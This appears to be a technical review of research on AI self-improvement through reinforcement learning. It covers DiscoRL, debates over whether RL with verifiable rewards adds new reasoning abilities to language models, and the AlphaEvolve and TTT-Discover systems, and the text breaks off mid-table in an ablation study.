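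Disco103 did better in other tests. After eight times as much navigation training, it overtook MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their training partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The two methods also differed in network size and in how they reused past experience, so the learning rule may not explain the whole difference.

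### Whether DiscoRL improves itself

People still supply much of the system, including the agent's architecture, the extra outputs, the form of the loss and the method for adjusting the meta-network, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article. The value function is particularly important. When the DeepMind team removed it, discovery produced a weaker rule.

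DiscoRL's agents have both discovered predictions and a human-designed value function, and the predictions seem to add to the value function without making it unnecessary. This need not conflict with the 2020 result, in which a rule with its own predictions beat one with a human-designed value function, because that comparison tested the predictions as a replacement for the value function.

The form of the meta-network also limits what the search can find. Meta-gradient updates make many small changes to this one network. They can't give the agents a new kind of output or test whether the reward measures the right thing. People would probably have to redesign the search before it could find a very different approach to RL.

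The upper level still uses a hand-designed RL method to estimate how an agent's weights affect its reward. There is some feedback between the levels, since better agents can reach later parts of a game and provide experience that earlier agents could not. But the hand-designed method does not improve along with the meta-network, so this is not recursive self-improvement as Liu and colleagues define it.

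A next step could be a swap test that runs discovery twice from the same random meta-network and with the same amount of computation, once with the usual method at the upper level and once with Disco103 in its place. LPG's success against A2C makes this worth trying. But Disco103 learned to train agents to play games, and it might be poor at improving a learning rule. Even if Disco103 did better than the usual method, a second round would be needed to show whether the gains continue.

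### Language models

Nobody appears to have published results from training a language model with Disco103. Asystemoffields converted the rule partly to try this, according to the forum post *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, which reports no results. The difference in scale is one obstacle. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments at every step, and DiscoRL needs a separate set of predictions for each action.

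Meta-gradients have already been useful for language models. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used them to estimate how much each piece of training data helps a model, and filtering out the less valuable data made training significantly more efficient. Most of this team also worked on DiscoRL. The memory tests by Kemaev and colleagues covered models with up to 16 billion parameters, but they measured the resources the calculation needed, not whether the models improved.

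Language models can also write new learning rules as programs, as in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026). In one experiment in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), such rules did worst on the tasks used in the search but best on unfamiliar ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO.

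## Language models trained on checkable answers

AI companies use RL on a large scale to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution to a mathematics question, or a piece of code, and earns a reward if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Models get much better at such problems, but researchers disagree about what the models have learned. RL may teach a model new methods, or it may only make the model reliable at methods it had already picked up from human text but rarely used. If RL adds only reliability, a model that trains on its own attempts will eventually run out of things to learn from them.

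Much of the dispute goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in early 2025. DeepSeek applied RL to a base model without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The trained model wrote long answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Many people concluded that RL had discovered these habits by itself, much as AlphaGo Zero had discovered moves in Go.

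Base models already have these habits, though. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer by the base model Qwen2.5-7B to a competition problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. The model first got a negative number, wrote that this was impossible and started again. After another failed attempt it reached the correct answer, 73. This was partly luck, because its last attempt contains two arithmetic slips of 100 that cancel out. But the model had not been trained with RL, so the habit of checking can arise without it.

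### How a right answer changes the model

Most of these studies use a policy gradient method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a verifier gives each one a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The method then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (*r* − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

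If one of eight answers is right, the average reward is 0.125. The right answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or word fragment) in the right answer and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try gets at least one right answer in only about 8% of groups of eight.

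Go was easier in this respect. One side wins every self-play game, so even two very weak players produce a useful reward. A language model trained this way also has no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's search to improve its attempts.

### One attempt or hundreds

To test whether RL adds new abilities, Yue and colleagues gave base models many more attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. To get a less noisy estimate, researchers draw *n* attempts at each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

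pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* are all wrong. With four attempts, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others.

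| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL more than quadrupled the model's success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1), while the number it could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell slightly. Both can happen because a problem counts as solved under pass@256 whether one attempt succeeds or most do. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so it will almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts. If RL raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 drops to 50%.

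Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and in problems with images, and with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On part of a coding benchmark, however, the RL model solved 20 problems, including one that the base model never solved.

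Some correct answers in the mathematics results could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read every correct answer to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was unclear, and they found sound reasoning for five of the other six. The sample is small, but coding tests, which are almost impossible to pass by luck, gave similar results.

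The RL models' answers were less varied, but this explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues made an RL model's choices more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's, the RL model still solved fewer problems at high *k*. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions did better than its base model at every *k*. A network of this size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but RL did not find the solutions.

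Mingjie Liu and colleagues, however, conclude in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands what a language model can solve. Longer training alone can't explain why their results differ from those of Yue and colleagues, whose pass@256 kept falling as they trained for longer. How the model explores probably matters too.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, gave the model a bonus for unusual answers. Their reward for each answer is

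*r* + β · *h*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *h*

where *h* is a list of numbers that represents the answer inside the model, Σ describes how the group's answers are spread out, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is large if few other answers in the group have a similar representation. The older bonus that Sutton and Barto describe depends on how often the system has tried each option, which is little help when almost every answer is worded differently. Comparing representations gets round this.

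On AIME 2024, the resulting model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO solved in 256. It also no longer fell behind its starting model when both had many attempts at each problem. Preserving the range of problems the starting model could solve is a smaller achievement than extending it, but Tuyls and colleagues also found that the new model's answers looked much more novel, judging by their probability under the base model.

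### Learning to combine skills

Competition problems are a poor test of novelty because nobody knows exactly what a base model was trained on. Artificial tasks avoid this problem. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model two functions, *f* and *g*, that transform strings of characters. They then used RL to train it on combinations such as *g*(*f*(*x*)), which they had kept out of its earlier training. The model learned to combine functions, and could then handle longer chains than any it had been trained on. The ability also transferred to a different task, for which the model had learned the individual skills but not how to combine them. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these gains.

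*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers controlled everything a model had learned before RL. They first trained it on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After RL, the model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. With a simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts, performance improved quickly and then stalled. This is strong evidence that RL can do more than repeated sampling, at least in a small artificial setting.

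*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, a model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, and could use new arrangements of operations. It learned balanced solutions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeply nested ones. It still struggled when the nesting was on the right, as in 2 + (3 × (7 + 5)).

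The gains also appear in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the second uses the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the models could sometimes solve the chains before this training.

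Other experiments found that models did not automatically combine their skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability to chain calculations, but only if the model had seen some two-part examples first. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

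Training on tasks that combine several skills seems to work better than training on each skill separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while practice on the individual skills carried over less well to combined tasks.

These results matter for self-improvement because combining skills could let a model make progress in stages. If a model succeeds at each of two steps 5% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes both about once in 400 attempts. If RL raises each success rate to 80%, it completes both in 64% of attempts and can then practise longer problems. But the failures in *OMEGA* and *Select and Improve* show that the steps are often not independent. A model also has to work out when to use each skill and how to pass its result to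 the next step.

### Credit for partial success

Partial credit can help language models too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to produce a particular film quotation, which it initially did about 0.5% of the time. When they rewarded only the exact quotation, its success rate rose to 10%. They then based the reward on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's text into the target, and the success rate rose to nearly 50%.

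They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0

The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*), so either factor can be zero. The first is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. The pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. Another language model judged each attempt and gave credit for any of five steps like these.

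| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.9% |
| Correct final answer only | 10.2% |
| Credit for each step | 92.2% |

Some of the trained model's valid solutions differed from the one the researchers had written. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits others attribute to RL come from all-or-nothing rewards.

The reward does matter a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show that partial credit can create an ability from nothing. The original model had a 3.9% success rate on the AIME problem, so it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 128 attempts. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer, until it almost never gave it. Neither reward raised that version's success rate above 0%, although partial credit did teach it to complete more of the steps.

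People also had to know the solution before they could reward its parts. This works for teaching a known method, but nobody can write down the steps of an undiscovered proof. Researchers would need a more general way to recognise progress, like the value estimates AlphaZero learned from finished games.

### A theorem about the base model's limits

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out mathematically how much a reward for each step can help. In their setting, an answer is a sequence of *N* tokens, the model chooses each from *V* options, and only one sequence is correct. Let α be the base model's chance of writing it. Leaving out slowly growing factors, the number of times training has to consult the verifier is about

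(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

Here ε is the target error rate for training, and γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. The value of 1/α is 100 when α is 1%, and a million when α is one in a million.

This is manageable as long as the base model does much better than blind guessing. A blind guesser's α is 1/*V*ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If an answer has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible answers. A program guessing at random a billion times a second would need more than 3,000 years on average to find the right one.

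Checking each step removes this exponential cost. If the verifier confirms whether the answer is correct so far, a blind guesser needs about 10 tries at each step, or 200 in all. A good base model makes both approaches cheaper:

| Chance of choosing the right option at each step | Average tries, checking only the end | Average tries, checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind guessing) | 10²⁰ | 200 |
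| 50% | about 1 million | 40 |
| 90% | about 8 | about 22 |

The last row counts each check of a single step as a try, which is why checking only the end looks cheaper there.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that a better algorithm can't, in general, avoid needing an exponential number of checks if it learns only whether final answers are right. To bring its error rate down to 5%, a model has to learn to solve all but the hardest 5% of problems. The number of checks this takes depends on the base model's chance of solving the hardest of the remaining problems. If the base model does no better than blind guessing on those, RL needs an exponential number of checks to improve on it in the worst case. More pre-training can raise that chance, but in the worst case this takes so many examples that pre-training alone would nearly reach the target error rate.

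The theorem's assumptions are strict. Only the last layer of the network learns, and the features it receives stay frozen. In real training, RL usually changes the whole network, so practice on easier problems may improve the features the model uses on harder ones. Real problems also have many acceptable solutions, which makes it easier to find one. The theorem concerns the worst case, and mathematics or programming may be much easier. Still, when Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on a standard mathematics test, they estimated that both had no chance of solving the hardest problems.

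The theorem's step-by-step verifier is also hard to build, because it has to detect whether an unfinished answer is on the way to the correct one. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a step follows logically from the previous ones, but a step can be valid without bringing the proof any closer to completion.

### Sharpening a base model without training it

If RL only makes a base model's likely answers likelier, which researchers call sharpening, the same results should be achievable without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. The base model gives every complete answer *x* a probability *p*(*x*). Power sampling draws answers in proportion to *p*(*x*) raised to a power greater than 1, which makes probable answers more likely and improbable ones less likely.

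For example, suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A leads to one possible answer, with a probability of 45%, and B leads to two, with probabilities of 28% and 27%. An ordinary sampler begins with B more often, because B's total is 55%. Power sampling with a power of 2 begins with A more often, because A's weight is 0.45² = 0.203 and B's is 0.28² + 0.27² = 0.151. It favours first steps that lead to a single high-probability answer. Making the model's choice of each token less random would instead make B even more likely, because the weights would be 0.45² for A and 0.55² for B.

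A program can't calculate this for every possible answer, so it revises one answer many times. Each time, it picks a random point in the answer, rewrites everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. Karan and Du report that, without a verifier, this method nearly matched GRPO on a standard set of mathematics problems and beat it on some other tasks, including coding.

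Sharpening can also explain why random rewards sometimes help. Clay and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that one Qwen model gets better at mathematics when trained with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics problems. The model writes its most probable answers most often, so those answers also receive the most rewards by chance, which helps only if they are mostly right. When Clay and colleagues trained a version of another model, OLMo 3, the same way, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%.

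Sharpening did much less for harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on three base models. It raised their scores on the standard mathematics problems by 2 to 4 percentage points, but RL's scores were still about 9 to 11 points higher. It did not consistently improve scores on AIME problems, and for Qwen3-4B, the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. A higher limit on response length might have helped, but the result is good evidence that RL does something beyond this kind of sharpening.

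### A few decisions make most of the difference

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of an answer that account for RL's gain. They used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and two versions of Qwen3-4B, the base model and one trained with GRPO. They built a hybrid that runs both versions at every step. When both assign the highest probability to the same next token, the hybrid samples the token from the base model. When their top tokens differ, it uses the RL model's.

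The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the RL model. With one attempt per problem, the base model solved 10.0% of the problems, the RL model 19.3% and the hybrid 18.4%. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain over the base model, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. About three-quarters of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined only changed the wording. Some replaced a conclusion with a check. For example, on the AIME equation that Clay and colleagues also used, the base model overlooked the pair that belongs to both groups, while the RL model and the hybrid checked for it.

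Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce this with a fixed rule. The base model's score fell to 4.5% when they forced it to write "Wait" at points where the RL model often does. The base model can write "Wait" and carry out a check, but RL appears to have taught the model when to do so.

The hybrid also did well with many attempts. A separate, larger set of runs gave these results:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
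|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the RL model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, but the hybrid did better than the RL model. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the confidence interval just includes zero, and the hybrid uses more computation per attempt. Even so, the RL model's choices seem more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, because the hybrid can use them while losing less of the base model's variety.

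The small number of changes also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the base model assigns a high average probability to the tokens in the RL model's answers, and concluded that it already contained those answers. But averaging hides large differences at a few tokens. If 40 tokens in a 1,000-token answer become ten times less probable, their measure changes by only about 10%, while the probability of that exact answer falls by a factor of 10⁴⁰. A high average is therefore weak evidence that the base model would have made the few decisions that matter. This doesn't prove that the base model couldn't reach the same result, since it could word the answer differently.

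### Three situations in which RL behaves differently

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. Qu distinguishes three situations:

- **Amplification.** The base model has the necessary skills and sometimes solves the whole problem. RL makes those successes more frequent, as in most of Yue and colleagues' experiments.
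- **Composition-limited.** The base model has the skills but rarely or never combines them correctly. RL can teach the combination, as it did for Yuan and colleagues, if the model occasionally succeeds during training.
- **Acquisition-limited.** The base model lacks at least one of the skills. It usually needs other training before RL can help.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applied in that order, they turn 58214 into 82145 and then 12145. Qu prepared three small models differently, then trained them all with the same RL method on problems that combine the operations. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved in one attempt, before and after RL.

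| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning the operations separately, all three models could carry out each one almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them. According to its training logs, before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to get learning started, even though Gemma had solved none of the test problems.

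RL also let some models solve more problems when given many attempts. With 300 combined examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B's pass@64 rose from 53% to 97%, whereas pass@256 fell in Yue and colleagues' experiment. The contrast fits Qu's account, since RL can add more to what a model can solve when the model knows the parts of a solution but seldom combines them. If Yuan and colleagues' models were already sometimes combining functions correctly, Qu's account would also explain why *Select and Improve* found that RL needed some combined examples first.

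Qu's categories are easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Real mathematics problems don't come with an agreed list of skills, and Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring individual skills predicts RL's success better than counting full solutions. The experiment also used artificial problems, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and only 150 training updates.

Most of the other studies are small too. Few of their models have more than 8 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues' longest run in the Omni-MATH experiment was 450 steps. In most of these studies, the model submits a single answer for grading and cannot run code and use the result to try again. A larger base model may already have skills that these models lack, and may sometimes combine them without help. The failures of small models are therefore weak evidence about what RL can add to frontier models,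 such as those that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026.

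## Training or searching on a single problem: TTT-Discover and AlphaEvolve

If only a right answer earns a reward, a language model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. But many problems in mathematics and engineering are scored by degree, for example by a program's running time, and any improvement on the record is a success. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover each use a language model on one such problem at a time. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as a coding agent for discovering algorithms, keeps the model fixed and improves a collection of programs. TTT-Discover, published in January 2026, also trains the model by RL while it works on the problem.

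### How AlphaEvolve searches

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. Each round, the system picks an earlier program from a database to modify, along with a few others as inspiration. These go into a prompt with their scores, and a language model proposes changes to the chosen program. The evaluator runs the changed program, and the database stores promising results for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model providing the mutations.

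AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, a fast one to produce many ideas and a more capable one to produce occasional better ones. Their weights did not change during the search, so everything the system found out about the problem was kept in the database and reached the models only through their prompts.

The programs that AlphaEvolve produces often search for a solution rather than construct one directly. In many of the mathematics problems, each program received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that made large early gains gave way to others that were better at fine adjustments. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematics problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

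### The 48-multiplication scheme

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method use. The scheme works for real and complex numbers, whereas AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme works only modulo 2.

The researchers started AlphaEvolve with a standard program that adjusts a scheme's coefficients step by step to reduce its error. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards whole and half numbers, and several other features. Most of these are familiar machine-learning techniques, so the search program looks like a new combination of known parts, even though the scheme it found improved on Strassen's.

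The saving grows with repeated use. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds of the new scheme take about 24% as many multiplications as the schoolbook method, compared with 26% for ten rounds of Strassen's.

Novikov and colleagues call the scheme the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. They acknowledge that earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods don't work when the entries are themselves matrices, so they can't speed up larger multiplications in the same way. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) cites an earlier announcement of a similar 48-multiplication result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48.

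AlphaEvolve's scheme does have an advantage over the earlier one, because it can be rewritten without complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that turns its complex coefficients into ordinary fractions while keeping the number of multiplications at 48. This matters in practice because one complex multiplication takes at least three ordinary ones. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) note that the earlier scheme cannot be written without complex numbers. They also present a version of AlphaEvolve's scheme with smaller rounding errors, though it uses slightly more additions and other simple operations.

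### Savings in data centres and in Gemini's training

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each available machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. If a job would use 20% of both, the score is −2.4. If it would use 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory, the score is −4.75, so the scheduler prefers the first machine. The rule favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly, which leaves less of either stranded.

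Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. They chose it over a deep RL system because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it. A trained policy was therefore not the best solution here, even though a simulator was available to train it.

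In the result closest to self-improvement, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel (a small program that runs on an AI chip) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel divides large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

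AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the system had found a way to train its own successors faster. But a 100-day training run would finish only one day earlier. The two percentages imply that this kernel accounts for only about 5% of training time, so any savings beyond that have to come from other parts of the training process.

A better Gemini probably makes AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements, since AlphaEvolve's results on matrix multiplication got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model. But using the saved day for more training would improve Gemini very little, and they did not test whether this saving made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving. AlphaEvolve also cut the time engineers needed to optimise the kernel from months to days, which may matter more because they could then optimise many more kernels.

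AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster for one model that Google runs on graphics chips. In a fourth project, it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, but other software independently found the same simplification later in the design process.

### How TTT-Discover trains during the search

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on its own attempts at a single problem. In each of 50 rounds, their method, TTT-Discover, picks eight starting points from its stock of earlier solutions, and the model writes 64 attempts to improve each one. An evaluator scores all 512 attempts, valid new solutions can join the stock, and an RL update changes the model before the next round. A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

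To choose which solutions to extend, TTT-Discover gives each solution *s* the score

Q(*s*) + c · P(*s*) · √(1 + T) / (1 + *n*(*s*))

*n*(*s*) is the number of times the search has extended *s* or its descendants, T is the total number of extensions, and c sets how much the search explores. P(*s*) is larger for higher-ranked solutions. With four stored solutions, for example, it is 40% for the best and 10% for the worst.

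The formula closely resembles the one in AlphaGo Zero's search, but Q(*s*) is the best reward reached from *s*, not the average. Suppose one solution has led to rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and another to 0.5 every time. The second has the higher average, but TTT-Discover gives the first a higher Q because it once led to 0.9.

The training objective follows the same idea. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward, which makes sense for a model that people will use many times. Here the model needs only one excellent solution, and its other attempts can all be poor. A breakthrough also barely raises the average. If the fastest known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, reducing the time to 1,900 might need a major new idea, yet a reward based on speed would rise by only about 5%.

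TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

for each starting solution, where R is an attempt's reward, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly the objective favours high rewards. For example, suppose one policy always earns 0.6, while another earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the rest of the time. The second has a lower average, 0.55. But with β = 10, J is about 7.8 for the second policy and 6.0 for the first, so the objective prefers the policy that sometimes does very well.

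In the update, the main part of an attempt's advantage is

A = e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1

Suppose eight of ten attempts get a reward of 0.5, one gets 0.9 and one gets 1.0. Training on the average reward would push the model only 1.3 times as strongly towards the best attempt as towards the runner-up. With β = 10, that ratio would be 3.8.

No single value of β works well throughout training. If β is too large early on, a lucky attempt can dominate the update and make training unstable, but if it is too small later, when all the good solutions have similar rewards, the advantages shrink and learning slows. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each group of attempts so that the weights are always as concentrated as if the update ignored half the attempts and weighted the others equally. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

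### Results against 25,600 samples

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model. The table also gives the best result from either of two versions of AlphaEvolve, where available.

| Problem | Better | Best human | AlphaEvolve | 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
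| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel, H100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA kernel, first test machine (microseconds) | Lower | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest | Higher | 566,997 | – | 554,171 | 567,062 |

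The Erdős problem, from 1955, is to divide the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups, A and B, so that when each member of B is subtracted from each member of A, the most frequent difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while A = {1, 4} and B = {2, 3} produce four different differences, each occurring only once. The bound in the table is for the count of the most frequent difference divided by *n*, as *n* becomes very large.

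Independent sampling from the untrained model beat AlphaEvolve's bound and achieved about 40% of TTT-Discover's improvement over the human record. AlphaEvolve used a different model, so this does not show that independent sampling is a better search method, only that much of the apparent gain from a new method can come from using a different model and making many attempts.

TTT-Discover's bound comes from an asymmetric function with 600 steps. AlphaEvolve's function is symmetric and has 95 steps, and the function behind the human record has 51. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the result, considers it straightforward to verify. The program that found the function combined gradient descent, hill-climbing and simulated annealing, all well-known methods. The new bound narrowed the gap between the human upper bound and the best lower bound, 0.379005, by less than 3%.

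TriMul is an operation in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. TTT-Discover's kernel for TriMul beat the fastest human entry to a programming competition by about 15% on Nvidia's H100 chip. On the older A100, it took less than half the time of the best human entry, although speed was measured only on the H100 during training. The competition's organisers found that the kernel used a similar strategy to the best human solutions but executed it better.

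The main trick was fusion, which combines several operations so the chip doesn't have to move intermediate results in and out of memory. Human competitors also used fusion, but most had not combined some of the more complicated operations. The kernel also stores numbers at lower precision. The organisers accepted this under the competition's rules but warned that it might cause errors in larger applications. The result is good evidence of skilled engineering, but it only weakly suggests a new idea.

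TTT-Discover did not beat the record on the second autocorrelation inequality, and its construction was worse than AlphaEvolve's. It also failed to beat the best human kernel for MLA, an attention method in DeepSeek's models, on any of three test machines. The researchers had trained it on a different type of chip from the one used in the competition. Most of its kernels relied on an existing automatic optimiser, which may have limited further gains.

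AtCoder runs contests in which competitors write programs for difficult optimisation problems. In the geometry contest, TTT-Discover started with another AI agent's program, which would have placed fifth, and improved it enough to place first. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolution system from Sakana AI, had improved the same program enough to place second without training a model. On one test dataset for removing noise from gene-activity data, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, against 0.70 for an open-source version of AlphaEvolve and 0.64 for the previous best method. Eric Sun, an MIT researcher who reviewed the work, cautioned that a better score might not lead to new biological insights.

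### How much the training contributed

Comparing TTT-Discover with independent samples does not isolate the effect of RL, because independent samples can't build on each other. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore reran the method on TriMul with parts of it removed, keeping the number of attempts the same.

| Extends earlier solutions | Training | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 5,352 |
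| No | Average reward | 5,329 |
| No | Favours the best, adjusted β | 5,274 |
| Yes | None | 2,061 |
| Yes | Average reward | 1,986 |
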